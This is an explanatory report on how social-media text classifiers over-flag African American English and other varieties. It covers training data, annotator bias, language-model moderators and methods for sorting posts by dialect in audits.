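# Dialect and Demographic Bias in Social-Media Text Classifiers and How Non-Programmers Can Audit Them

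## Text classifiers on social media and the errors an audit looks for

Social-media companies host far more posts than their staff could read, so they use software to do much of the initial screening. A text classifier is a program that takes a piece of text and returns a label, such as "hateful" or "harmless", or a score, such as how toxic the text is. Companies use the result to decide which posts to delete, which to show to fewer people and which to pass to a human moderator. Classifiers make more mistakes on some dialects, languages and communities than on others. An audit is a planned test of whether a system's errors follow such a pattern. The organisation that runs the system can carry one out, and so can outsiders, including people who don't program.

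### From post to decision

Suppose someone publicly writes to a friend, "you're such an idiot, see you at eight". The platform passes the text to a classifier, which returns a score, say 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. Other software then compares the score with a threshold, above which the platform flags a text. At a threshold of 0.5, the platform would flag this post for further action, but at 0.8 the post would stay up and its author would never learn that it had been scored.

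What happens next varies. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a model that predicts whether a post is, for instance, hate speech, and a separate system that determines whether to delete the post, demote it (show it to fewer people) or send it to human reviewers. The reviewers' decisions then become further training data. Older documentation for Coral, a program for running comment sections, describes first warning anyone whose comment scored above the threshold and giving them a chance to rewrite it. If the new version scored below the threshold, it appeared as normal. Otherwise, it went into a queue, where a moderator saw the score and accepted or rejected the comment.

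Coral took its scores from Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017 and is closing at the end of 2026. A higher Perspective score means little more than that the model is more confident that a text is toxic. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) explains that a score of 0.62, though it looks like a percentage, does not correspond to how severe a comment is, how common such comments are, or how many annotators (the people who label texts for training or testing) would agree. Jigsaw scaled the scores against a collection that was half toxic and half harmless, unlike any real comment section. Perspective also scored each text in isolation, so the remark about the idiot would get the same score between strangers as between friends.

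People choose the threshold, sometimes casually. According to Hartmann and colleagues, researchers who used Perspective set it separately for each study and often did not report it. Platforms also change their thresholds. In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would tune its filters to require much higher confidence before removing a post, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*. A complaint that "the algorithm deleted my post" may therefore concern the score, the threshold or the action attached to it, and someone who sees only the deletion cannot tell which.

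### Word lists, trained classifiers and language models

The simplest systems are word lists, which flag any text that contains a listed word. They usually give no score, only a match or no match. An advantage is that anyone with access to the list can see what triggered a flag, but matching ignores how a writer uses a word. A list that includes "kill" flags a threat containing the word, but also flags "I'd kill for a coffee". Word lists also miss everything written in a language or script they do not cover.

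A trained classifier starts from examples instead. Developers collect posts, annotators label each one as harmful or harmless, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its output matches the labels as closely as possible. OpenAI notes in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) that the classifier never receives the written policy. Annotators apply the policy, and the classifier infers a boundary from what the texts labelled unsafe have in common and how they differ from the rest. If those texts share a feature that has nothing to do with harm, that feature can become part of the boundary. Trained classifiers are quick and cheap to run, but developers must retrain them when the policy changes. They also contain no list to inspect, so an auditor learns how one behaves mainly by giving it texts.

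Large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, can take the written policy as input together with a post and return a verdict, often with reasoning. Moderators can then change the rules by editing a document. A guard model is a language model built to judge in this way whether text is unsafe. This approach takes more time and computing power, and in 2025 OpenAI reported that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples could still do better than its own policy-reading model. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select the texts that deserve attention, and the slower model reviews those. Auditors will probably meet such combinations more often, since companies are moving towards language models for moderation. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a phased move of this kind.

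A classifier that follows a written policy still needs a threshold. Qwen3Guard, a guard model released in 2025, can return "Controversial" as well as "Unsafe", and whoever uses it has to decide whether a controversial post counts as flagged. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) had to make that decision when they tested it in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*. A fair policy can still produce unfair results, because how well the model handles a dialect or language depends on its training.

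### Toxicity and hate speech

Classifiers also differ in what they detect. Many detect toxicity, which covers rude language in general. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* counts a comment as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably make someone leave the conversation. Whether a text is hate speech depends on whom it attacks and why. The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* applies the term to communication that attacks a person or group, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, on the basis of their religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, gender or another identity factor. This is a working definition, and international law has no universal definition of hate speech.

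Some readers may find "You're such an idiot" toxic, but it is not hate speech. A calm sentence proposing that people of a certain religion should lose the right to vote clearly meets the United Nations' definition of hate speech, even though it contains no rude words.

An auditor has to settle which of the two is at issue, because the definition determines what counts as an error. A toxicity classifier that gives the calm sentence a low score may be working as its developers intended, but a platform that relies on it to find hate speech would miss that sentence. Definitions can also be inconsistent within a single system. Perspective's public definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that the instructions to annotators accepted either one, so a comment that was merely rude could be labeled toxic in the training data.

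### Over-flagging and under-flagging

Once people have agreed on a definition and used it to sort a set of posts, they can count a classifier's mistakes. The table shows the results of an invented test on 100 posts, 20 harmful and 80 harmless.

| | Classifier flags it | Classifier lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful post** | 15 (correct) | 5 (under-flagging) |
| **Harmless post** | 8 (over-flagging) | 72 (correct) |

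Over-flagging means marking harmless posts as harmful. The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the classifier flags, here 8 out of 80, or 10%. Under-flagging means letting harmful posts pass. The false negative rate, or miss rate, is the share of harmful posts that get through, here 5 out of 20, or 25%. The classifier labels 87 of the 100 posts correctly, but that overall figure doesn't show either error rate.

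People often confuse the false positive rate with the share of flagged posts that are harmless. The classifier flagged 23 posts, and 8 of them were harmless, so that share is about 35%. A moderator working through the queue cares about this figure, while someone who posts harmless things and wonders how likely the system is to flag them cares about the 10% false positive rate.

Moving the threshold changes both error rates, usually in opposite directions. Suppose the table comes from a threshold of 0.7 and the platform lowers it to 0.5. Every post that scored above 0.7 also scores above 0.5, so the change can only add flags. Some of the newly flagged posts are harmful, so the misses might fall from 5 to 2, which lowers the miss rate to 10%. Others are harmless, so the false flags might rise from 8 to 20, which raises the false positive rate to 25%. Raising the threshold does the reverse.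 Meta describes the same dilemma, saying that technology that is too aggressive will remove millions of posts that break no rule, while technology that is not aggressive enough will fail to act on copies of posts that do.

The trade-off exists because the scores of harmful and harmless posts overlap. To lower both error rates, developers have to improve the classifier so that it more reliably scores harmful posts above harmless ones. Some overlap will remain as long as the classifier is given only the text. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of "don't tell your mum about our chats", which a child might receive from an unknown adult or from an older sibling planning a surprise present. Both messages get the same score because their words are identical, so no threshold can separate them.

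Every classifier makes errors, so an audit looks for systematic error, which falls more heavily on some people than on others for a reason built into the system. Suppose the 80 harmless posts come in equal numbers from two communities. If the 8 false flags fell at random, each community would get about 4, and a split of 5 and 3 would be unsurprising. A split of 7 and 1 gives false positive rates of 17.5% and 2.5%, but every number in the table stays the same. Eight errors are too few to show whether the gap is systematic. Testing more posts would help, because a gap that arose by chance tends to shrink as the test grows, while a systematic one persists.

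Someone who writes 20 harmless posts a month can expect a false flag about every two months at the lower rate, and three or four a month at the higher rate. In July 2026, the digital-rights group EFF described moderation failures that suppress marginalised groups as "not incidental" and a predictable result of automating complex judgements about language and culture.

Sabadin and colleagues argue that over-flagging, which silences people, and under-flagging, which leaves them exposed to abuse, tend to affect the same communities. They concede that this is largely an inference, with direct support in only a few places, but their practical warning doesn't depend on it. Raising a threshold to spare a dialect's speakers from false flags also lets through more of the abuse aimed at them, so an audit that measures only one error rate can recommend a harmful fix.

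### Dialects and their rules

A dialect is a form of a language shared by a group of people, with its own grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation. Everyone speaks at least one. Standard American English (SAE), the variety that US schools teach, is a dialect too. Whether people call something a dialect or a language depends more on politics than on grammar. The Linguistic Society of America's *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997) gives the example of the Chinese "dialects", whose speakers cannot understand each other, while speakers of Swedish and Norwegian, two "languages", generally can. An audit can ignore the distinction and use the word "variety" for both, as well as for mixed-language writing and writing in another script.

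Researchers have documented over-flagging best for African American English (AAE), which linguists also call African American Vernacular English or African American Language. ORAAL's *What is African American Language?*, from a University of Oregon project, describes it as a continuum because not every speaker uses all of its features. Many but not all African Americans speak it, and so do some people who are not African American. A classifier's treatment of AAE is therefore related to, but not the same as, its treatment of Black users.

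AAE has its own grammatical rules, though outsiders often hear it as SAE with mistakes. For example, speakers can omit "is", as in "He in the kitchen", which the linguist Lisa Green gives in *Example 14-100* of an online atlas of language structures. But they can omit the verb only under certain conditions. ORAAL's *AAL Linguistic Patterns* notes that "am" always stays, so "I coming over" is not a sentence of AAE. The linguist Geoffrey Pullum, in *African American Vernacular English Is Not Standard English with Mistakes*, writes that the verb also stays when it is in the past tense, negative or stressed, as it is at the end of "Couldn't nobody say what color he is". Russian, Arabic and Hungarian have comparable rules.

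AAE also uses "be" for something that happens repeatedly. "He be singin'" means that he usually sings, not that he is singing now. SAE needs an extra word such as "usually" to make the distinction. AAE can also mark a single negative several times, as in "I ain't never had no money". Other vernacular dialects of English do this too, according to ORAAL.

An auditor can use these rules to write test sentences. "She is at the library" and "She at the library" mean the same thing, and neither is harmful. If a classifier gives the second sentence a higher score, the grammar caused the difference.

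### Lay auditors

Developers can test only the phrases they think of, and they may never have encountered many of the phrases that matter here. This is the main reason to involve lay auditors, who audit a system without programming and are often members of an affected community or experts on discrimination. Someone who knows that friends greet each other with a word that outsiders take for a slur can write a test for over-flagging, and someone who knows which innocent-looking nickname people currently use to insult the group can write one for under-flagging. Sabadin and colleagues want native speakers from the community to write or validate the test cases for every variety, because machine-translated sentences test only how a classifier handles translated text.

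People who know a community's language may still not know how a system treats everyone else. Someone who has seen three friends lose harmless posts has good reason to be suspicious, but doesn't know how many harmless posts by other people the system removed that same week.

An audit tests the suspicion. The auditors first decide which error, groups and definition of harm to examine, then collect real posts or write test sentences. They run the texts through the classifier, compare error rates between groups and ask people who know the dialect to check the apparent errors. They report the findings to whoever can correct the system, and run the test again after the correction.

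## How training data teaches a classifier to penalise a dialect or a community

A classifier reproduces patterns in its training examples, so a false flag often results from decisions people made long before anyone wrote the post. Bias can enter when developers filter text or choose posts to label, when annotators label those posts, and during training itself. Researchers have studied the labelling much more closely than the filtering.

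### Text that developers filter out

Developers who want English text usually run language-identification software on the posts they collect and discard any that it classifies as another language. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019), citing 2017 work by Su Lin Blodgett and Brendan O'Connor, reports that widely used programs of this kind are more likely to misclassify AAE as non-English. The loss is easy to overlook because the finished collection contains no record of the discarded posts.

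Toxicity filters can have the same effect. Before training a language model, developers may run a toxicity classifier over the text and remove whatever scores high. As an invented example, suppose that AAE makes up 5% of the harmless text in a collection, and that the filter wrongly removes 40% of the AAE but only 10% of the rest. AAE then falls to about 3.4% of the harmless text that remains. A model trained on what is left has fewer examples of people using the dialect to talk about dinner or football. If developers build their next filter from that model, it may remove even more AAE. The loss from a real filter depends on its error rates and threshold.

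### Searching for abuse by keyword

Thomas Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.1% to 3% of tweets are abusive, depending on the kind of abuse, so a random sample of 10,000 tweets might contain only ten examples of one kind. Researchers who need thousands of examples therefore search for tweets that contain particular words. Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy collected tweets that contained any of 17 terms. For a collection published in 2017 (the "Davidson tweets" below), Davidson and others searched for terms from Hatebase, a crowdsourced dictionary of hate speech.

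Hatebase includes words whose main meaning is harmless, such as "bird" and "yankees". It also includes words that are common in AAE, some of which Twitter users wrote far more often than other entries. The Davidson tweets therefore contain a disproportionate amount of AAE, which the search selected for words that many annotators find offensive. A dialect can be scarce in general training text and over-represented in a collection of abuse, and in both cases the model is trained on too little of the dialect's everyday use.

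Words for groups of people can also appear mainly in abusive comments. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, found this pattern in the data for a toxicity classifier. They had trained it at Jigsaw on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. About a tenth of the comments in their test set were toxic, and if the same was true of the training set, more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. A program trained on such data can match the labels fairly well by treating the word as a sign of toxicity. "Queer" and "homosexual" were also much more common in toxic comments than overall, while "heterosexual" was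 slightly less common.

To test whether the imbalance affected the scores, Dixon and colleagues changed the data and trained the classifier again. They added 4,620 passages containing the affected words, taken from Wikipedia articles. Nearly all the passages were harmless, and adding them was meant to bring each word's share of toxic examples into line with the rest of the collection. They also balanced the passages by length, because toxic comments tend to be short and the classifier was sensitive to length. For comparison, they trained one classifier on the original comments alone and another on those comments plus 4,620 randomly chosen passages from Wikipedia articles. All three classifiers had the same design, and the team trained each ten times because results vary between runs.

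The test used sentence templates with a gap for an identity word. "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" is harmless whichever word fills the gap, and "I hate all ___" is toxic. Filling the templates produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Every word appeared in the same templates, so a difference between the error rates for "gay" and "Canadian" had to come from the words themselves. Dixon and colleagues calculated the false positive rate for each word and added up how far each rate was from the overall rate. The random passages increased that total by 5%. The targeted passages reduced it by 29% and also shrank the differences in miss rates, and the classifier separated toxic from harmless comments about as well as before.

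The comparison with random passages makes this good evidence of cause. Adding more encyclopaedic text did not help by itself, so the imbalance must have produced at least part of the bias. About 70% of the variation in false positive rates remained, perhaps because an encyclopaedia article that mentions gay people is not much like a comment by a gay person. The experiment also concerns the groups that a comment mentions, so it does not test posts written in a dialect, which may mention no group.

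### What annotators bring to the labels

Annotators often see a post by itself, without knowing who wrote it or for whom. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined how this affects the labelling of AAE in two widely used collections. In the Davidson tweets, at least three crowdworkers labelled each of about 25,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive or neither. In a collection by Antigoni-Maria Founta and others (the "Founta tweets"), five crowdworkers labelled each of about 100,000 tweets as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. Sap and colleagues used a program to estimate, from each tweet's words, the probability that it was in AAE.

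That probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the Davidson tweets and about 0.35 with "abusive" in the Founta tweets, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. The correlations with the hate speech labels were much weaker, at −0.06 in the Davidson tweets and 0.14 in the Founta tweets, so annotators tended to treat AAE as rude more than as hateful. To check whether a single word was responsible, Sap and colleagues recalculated the correlations without the tweets containing a given word, and repeated this for every word in the vocabulary. The correlations held up except the one with "hateful" in the Founta tweets, which fell from 0.14 to 0.05 without tweets containing the form of the n-word that ends in "-a", which many Black speakers use in a friendly or neutral way.

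Such a correlation could mean that annotators misread harmless AAE, or that the keyword search had picked out AAE tweets that were ruder than average. Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment that changed the instructions but kept the tweets the same. They took 1,351 tweets from the two collections and asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, whether each tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. Workers could answer yes, maybe or no.

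The 110 workers in the control group saw only the tweet. Another 143 also saw its estimated dialect, with a note that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them. The 81 workers in the third group saw a similar note and were also told that the person who wrote an AAE tweet was probably Black. Five workers in each group judged each tweet. The table shows the share of "yes" answers for the AAE tweets.

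| Question | Tweet only | With dialect | With author's likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could it be offensive to anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Is it offensive to you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

All of the reductions are statistically significant except the one from 26.9% to 23.2%. Since the text was identical, some of the "offensive" labels on AAE must depend on what annotators know about the speaker. It is harder to say how much better the new answers are, because the notes practically told workers which words to excuse, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that people may also have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. About three quarters of the workers were white. The team did not train a classifier on the new labels, so the experiment does not show whether they would change a classifier's errors.

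Annotators' own beliefs also affect their ratings, but the effect depends on the type of post. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, had 641 people in the United States rate 15 posts: five with swear words, five in AAE and five with anti-Black content. The participants also answered a standard set of questions that measures racist beliefs. People who scored higher on it rated the anti-Black posts as much less racist (a correlation of −0.57). They also rated the AAE posts as more racist, but the correlation was only 0.09. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in ratings that it accounts for, which is about a third for the anti-Black posts and less than 1% for the AAE posts. Racist beliefs may therefore explain much of the under-flagging of abuse against Black people, but very little of the over-flagging of AAE.

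A second study, with 173 people and 571 posts, found somewhat clearer links between conservative politics and harsher ratings of AAE. The first study found no significant difference between Black and white participants in how offensive they rated the AAE posts. Hiring more Black annotators may therefore help less than one would hope, although the first study used only five posts, and Black annotators do not necessarily speak AAE.

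Labellers' knowledge of discrimination does not seem to be enough to prevent bias either. Waseem had feminist and anti-racism activists label some tweets from the Waseem and Hovy collection, along with new ones from the same search. Davidson and colleagues found that a classifier trained on the activists' labels still marked AAE tweets as sexist almost twice as often as SAE tweets. The makers of these collections also did not always consider whether labellers were familiar with the language. According to Davidson and colleagues, 48% of the workers who labelled the Founta tweets were in Venezuela, and Founta's team did not consider whether this affected the results.

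### What training adds

During training, a classifier gives more weight to any feature that helps it match the labels. Suppose annotators marked 70% of the tweets containing "finna" (AAE for "about to") as offensive, but only 20% of the others. The classifier will match more labels if it raises a tweet's offensiveness score whenever "finna" appears, even if the annotators were always reacting to some other word. It will then give "I'm finna cook" a higher score than "I'm about to cook".

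In this way, a classifier can become harsher than the people who labelled its examples. Sap and colleagues trained one on most of the Davidson tweets and tested it on the rest. It marked 46.3% of the AAE tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive as offensive, compared with 9.0% of such SAE tweets (in this study, tweets with wording typical of white Americans). A classifier trained on the Founta tweets wrongly marked 26.0% of AAE tweets and 4.5% of SAE tweets as abusive. A developer who used the first classifier to filter offensive text out of training data could lose nearly half of the inoffensive AAE.

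Overall accuracy did not reveal the problem, because the classifier trained on the Davidson tweets was right about 94.3% of AAE tweets and only 87.5% of SAE tweets. This is presumably because annotators labelled so many of the AAE tweets in that collection offensive that a program can call almost all of them offensive and usually match the labels. The classifier also wrongly passed 7.9% of the SAE tweets that annotators had labelled offensive or hateful, compared with 1.1% of such AAE tweets, so these errors favoured SAE.

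Sap and colleagues then ran both classifiers on tweets from outside the two collections. The classifier trained on the Davidson tweets gave AAE tweets an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for SAE tweets, a roughly twofold difference that later work often cites. The classifier trained on the Founta tweets produced a similar ratio for "abusive". Among tweets by people who had reported their race in a survey, those by Black users were rated about 1.5 times as likely to be "offensive" as those by white users. A smaller ratio makes sense because many Black people write some or all of their tweets in SAE.

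Davidson and colleagues looked for the same pattern in five collections. Besides the four already described (Waseem and Hovy's, Waseem's, the Davidson tweets and the Founta tweets), they used one by Jennifer Golbeck and others, who had labelled tweets as harassment or not. For each collection, they trained a simple classifier that considers only which words and short phrases a tweet contains, then ran it on random samples of tweets by people who mostly wrote in AAE and by people who mostly wrote in SAE. A ratio above 1 means the classifier chose the label more often for the AAE sample. Davidson and colleagues calculated the ratios from unrounded percentages.

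| Training collection | Label | AAE tweets | SAE tweets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Racism | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5 |
| | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem | Racism | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0 |
| | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| | Racism and sexism | 0.2% | 0.1% | 1.1 |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
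| Founta | Hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |
| | Spam | 2.8% | 1.5% | 1.9 |

Nine of the eleven ratios are significantly above 1. The two exceptions are for racism, which those classifiers almost never predicted. Most of the racist examples in Waseem and Hovy's collection were anti-Muslim, and a single user wrote 99% of them, so a classifier could learn little about racism in general.

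The percentages in the table are shares of all tweets, not false positive rates, because nobody had checked which tweets were harmful. Part of each gap could be real if AAE tweets were more often offensive, and both research teams acknowledge that they could not rule this out. This objection applies less to Sap and colleagues' figures of 46.3% and 9.0%, which cover only tweets that annotators had judged not offensive.

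### Dialect or swear words?

The classifiers might be reacting only to swear words and slurs, which are not equally common in the two sets of tweets. In Davidson and colleagues' data, the "-a" form of the n-word appeared in 2.25% of the AAE tweets and 0.15% of the SAE tweets, and "bitch" appeared in 1.7% and 0.5%. If these words fully explained the gaps, the gaps should disappear among tweets that contain the same word.

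Most of the gaps shrank. Among tweets with the "-a" form, the ratio for "offensive" in the classifier trained on the Davidson tweets fell from 2.7 to 1.2, and the ratio for hate speech fell from 2.6 to 0.9, which means SAE tweets were now slightly more likely to get the hate speech label. The ratio for "abusive" in the Founta classifier fell from 2.2 to 1.3. But among tweets with "bitch", the gap in the Founta classifier's hateful label grew, with AAE tweets getting the label 2.7 times as often as SAE tweets. The classifier trained on the Davidson tweets marked about 99% of tweets containing "bitch" as offensive, whatever the dialect, so the lack of a gap there is little evidence of equal treatment. Davidson and colleagues note that other swear words could explain the remaining gaps, but they suspect that harmless features of AAE also play a part.

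Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, tested the question more directly. They used a more advanced language model to train two classifiers, one on the Davidson tweets and one on the Founta tweets. In about 6,000 tweets that were very probably in AAE, they replaced the swear words with inoffensive words of similar meaning, then ran the classifiers again. The share labelled hateful, abusive or offensive fell by roughly 20 to 30%. The researchers also sorted tweets by four kinds of AAE grammar, including auxiliary verbs and markers such as the habitual "be". The classifiers treated all four much alike, and the researchers concluded that grammar had little impact.

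Bose, Pandey and Fund repeated the swear-word part of the study in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*. They broadly confirmed the result but found that the size of the effect depended on how they replaced the words. The rewording experiment also used only AAE tweets. Replacing swear words would presumably lower the scores of SAE tweets too, so the 20 to 30% measures how many flags depend on swearing, and the gap between the dialects may have closed by less. Most of the flagged tweets stayed flagged after the rewording. Some of those tweets may have been harmful, and in others the classifier may have reacted to slang or spelling, which are also part of written AAE.

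Swearing in general does not seem to trigger false flags. Sabadin and colleagues cite published tests in which four classifiers almost always passed harmless swearing such as "That's a great fucking idea" but wrongly flagged between about 60% and 82% of harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs. They attribute this to ordinary training data, which contains plenty of friendly swearing but few examples of slurs used in solidarity.

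Word choice and grammar are also hard to separate. In AAE, "his ass" can simply mean "him". In 2019, Sap and colleagues reported that Perspective scored "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95% and "I saw him yesterday" at 6%. A classifier that reacts to the word "ass" penalises an ordinary AAE construction, even if a missing "is" doesn't affect its scores. So the rival explanation is largely right about these older classifiers, but they can still be biased against the dialect. An audit that tests only sentences like "She at the library" could find almost no gap while speakers of the dialect continue to lose posts.

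### Which causes remain in language models

A general-purpose language model can apply a written policy without being trained on tweets labelled offensive, so that source of bias is less direct. But people still choose its training text and judge its answers. Chatbot developers often ask annotators to pick the better of two answers, then use those choices to train a reward model, a program that scores possible answers. They then use the scores to adjust the chatbot. If the reward model scores a dialect wrongly, the chatbot can pick up the error before anyone uses it to moderate a post.

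Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They used software to translate all the texts into AAE and checked how often each model still scored the better answer higher. Every model did worse in AAE, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One prompt asked for the PIN of a partner's iPhone. A reward model scored the refusal higher in SAE, but in AAE it gave the higher score to the answer that revealed the PIN. AAE was scarce in the annotators' data, which Mire and colleagues consider a plausible but partial explanation.

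All 17 models also gave the AAE version of an answer a lower score than the SAE version, often by a wide margin. This may be due more to the translation software than to the dialect. AAE speakers who checked part of the software's output found it only moderately natural. When people had written both versions, six models scored SAE higher, nine scored AAE higher and two showed no clear difference. But these human-written pairs were mostly tweets without a prompt, unlike the text that reward models normally score. A fair test would need prompts and answers written by AAE speakers.

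Scarce training data is still a problem in languages other than English. According to Sabadin and colleagues, developers of guard models got much of their non-English training data by machine-translating English examples. The researchers tested five systems in eleven languages. The more capable systems were better at telling harmful texts from harmless lookalikes in nine languages, but still did about as well as guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters. The gap between the best- and worst-served languages was therefore larger for the more capable systems.

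Current language models also still react to harmless surface features. In October 2026, *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared seven of them with human raters on comments from news sites. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, labelled 1.25 million of these comments. Among those that most raters considered harmless, it flagged 12% of the comments without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words, while a single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. Haiku labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". All seven models over-flagged comments containing "you", and showing Haiku the comment that someone was replying to did not fix the problem.

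"You" belongs to no particular dialect, so this is not evidence that the models penalise AAE. But it does mean that replacing a trained classifier with a language model doesn't remove the underlying weakness. A community whose members mostly talk to one another would probably get more false flags than one whose members mostly post announcements. Choosing the model that agrees best with human raters doesn't guard against misleading results. When Yue and Vance adjusted Haiku and Google's Gemma 3 to flag as many comments as the raters did, Haiku agreed with the raters more often than Gemma. Yet Haiku's flags wrongly showed toxicity rising as a conversation went deeper, while Gemma's showed it falling, as the raters' did.

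## Sorting real posts by dialect, language and community

To compare error rates between groups, an auditor has to know each post's group, which is rarely recorded. An auditor can estimate it from the post's words, ask the author, choose accounts whose owners are publicly known members of a group, or have native speakers collect and label posts. An auditor can also sample a platform's posts at random and sort them afterwards. These methods do not all measure the same thing, since sorting posts by dialect gives a different result from sorting them by the author's race.

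### Estimating dialect from words and places

Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, built the model that both Sap and colleagues and Davidson and colleagues later used to find AAE tweets. They did not know anyone's race, so they began with location. From an archive of 16 billion tweets from 2013, they took the 90 million whose coordinates matched a US census block group, an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 residents. To focus on casual conversation, they removed retweets, tweets with links or several hashtags, and all tweets by people with 1,000 or more followers. That left 59.2 million tweets by 2.8 million people. These people all shared their location, so they may differ from other users.

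For each tweet, the researchers looked up what percentage of the block group's residents were white, Black, Hispanic and Asian. They averaged these percentages over all of a person's tweets. Someone who tweets equally often from a home area that is 70% Black and a work area that is 20% Black gets an average of 45% Black. These averages describe the places a person tweets from, so the person could belong to any group.

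The next step connects places with words. The model has four categories, one for each census group, and each category has its own estimates of how common every word is. A tweet can draw on several categories at once, so statisticians call this a mixed-membership model. The program puts every word of every tweet provisionally into one category, then goes through the words again and reassigns each one at random. A category's chance of getting the word is proportional to this product (leaving out a small correction for rare words):

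*how common the word is in the category × (the tweet's other words now in the category + 10 × the category's share in the author's figures) ÷ (the tweet's other words + 10)*

In an invented six-word tweet, two of the five words not being sorted are currently in the Black category. If the author's figure is 60%, the part after the first multiplication sign is (2 + 6) ÷ 15, or 0.53. If the figure is 10%, it is (2 + 1) ÷ 15, or 0.20. When a word such as "dinner" is about equally common in all four categories, its category depends on the author's neighbourhood and the rest of the tweet. The spelling "iont" ("I don't") is 931 times as common in the Black category as outside it, so it nearly always ends up there.

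The program repeats this 300 times. A tweet's final estimate is the share of its words in each category, averaged over the last 50 rounds. An estimate of 0.8 for the Black category means that the program assigned about 80% of the tweet's words to that category. It does not mean that the author has an 80% chance of being Black, or that there is an 80% chance a linguist would call the tweet AAE.

The researchers chose the 10 in the formula, which gives the author's neighbourhood as much weight as ten words. Tweets in their samples averaged only 9.4 words. Blodgett and O'Connor (2017), in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, note that an estimate can be high because of where the author tweets or which words the tweet contains. They hesitated to call the sorted tweets "AAE" and "SAE", since the model finds only language associated with a neighbourhood's demographics.

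Still, the model detects the dialect. Blodgett and colleagues checked 31 spellings that earlier studies had linked to AAE pronunciation, and 30 were at least as common in the Black category as outside it. They also compared tweets by people whose language fell mostly in the Black category with tweets by those whose language fell mostly in the white one. Habitual "be" was about 12 times as common in the first group, and "done" for a completed action, as in "I done laughed so hard", was about 9 times as common.

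### What a cut-off selects

Researchers turn the estimates into groups with a cut-off, often 0.8. Blodgett and colleagues applied it to people, keeping all tweets by anyone with an estimate of at least 0.8 for the Black or white category and less than 0.05 for the Hispanic and Asian categories combined. This gave them 830,000 tweets for the Black category and 7.3 million for the white one, about 14% of the collection in total. Davidson and colleagues also applied 0.8 to people but allowed up to 0.10 for the other two categories, which gave them 1.1 million and 14.5 million tweets. Blodgett and O'Connor applied the cut-off to single tweets instead. Someone who writes AAE to friends and SAE to colleagues would probably be excluded when the cut-off applies to people, but could have tweets in both groups when it applies to tweets.

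Either way, the audit compares only the two ends of a range, so the gap between them may be larger than the gap most Black users experience.

Raising the cut-off does not produce purer AAE either. Blodgett and colleagues counted three AAE verb constructions, including habitual "be", in tweets at each level of the estimate. All three became more common up to about 0.7 to 0.8 and less common above that. The researchers suggest that tweet length may explain this, because tweets with estimates of 0.8 to 0.9 averaged 8.6 words and those above 0.9 only 7.1. Short tweets have less room for grammatical constructions, and the formula gives the neighbourhood more weight when a tweet has few words. Blodgett and O'Connor report that 41.7% of the tweets above the cut-off for the Black category had five words or fewer.

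Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, took 10,000 tweets scoring above 0.8 from each end of the same collection. A few of them show what kind of tweet passes this cut-off.

| Tweet | Black category | White category |
|---|---|---|
| "I did not mean to say dat" | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| "Smh" | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| "Roll Tide Roll!!! 2013 BCS National Champions" | 0.00 | 0.98 |

The spelling "dat" reflects a pronunciation common in AAE. "Smh" is an internet abbreviation for "shaking my head" and contains no grammar, so its estimate probably depends largely on where the author was. The third tweet cheers for the University of Alabama's football team, and its topic is enough to put it in the white category even though nothing in it is specific to a dialect.

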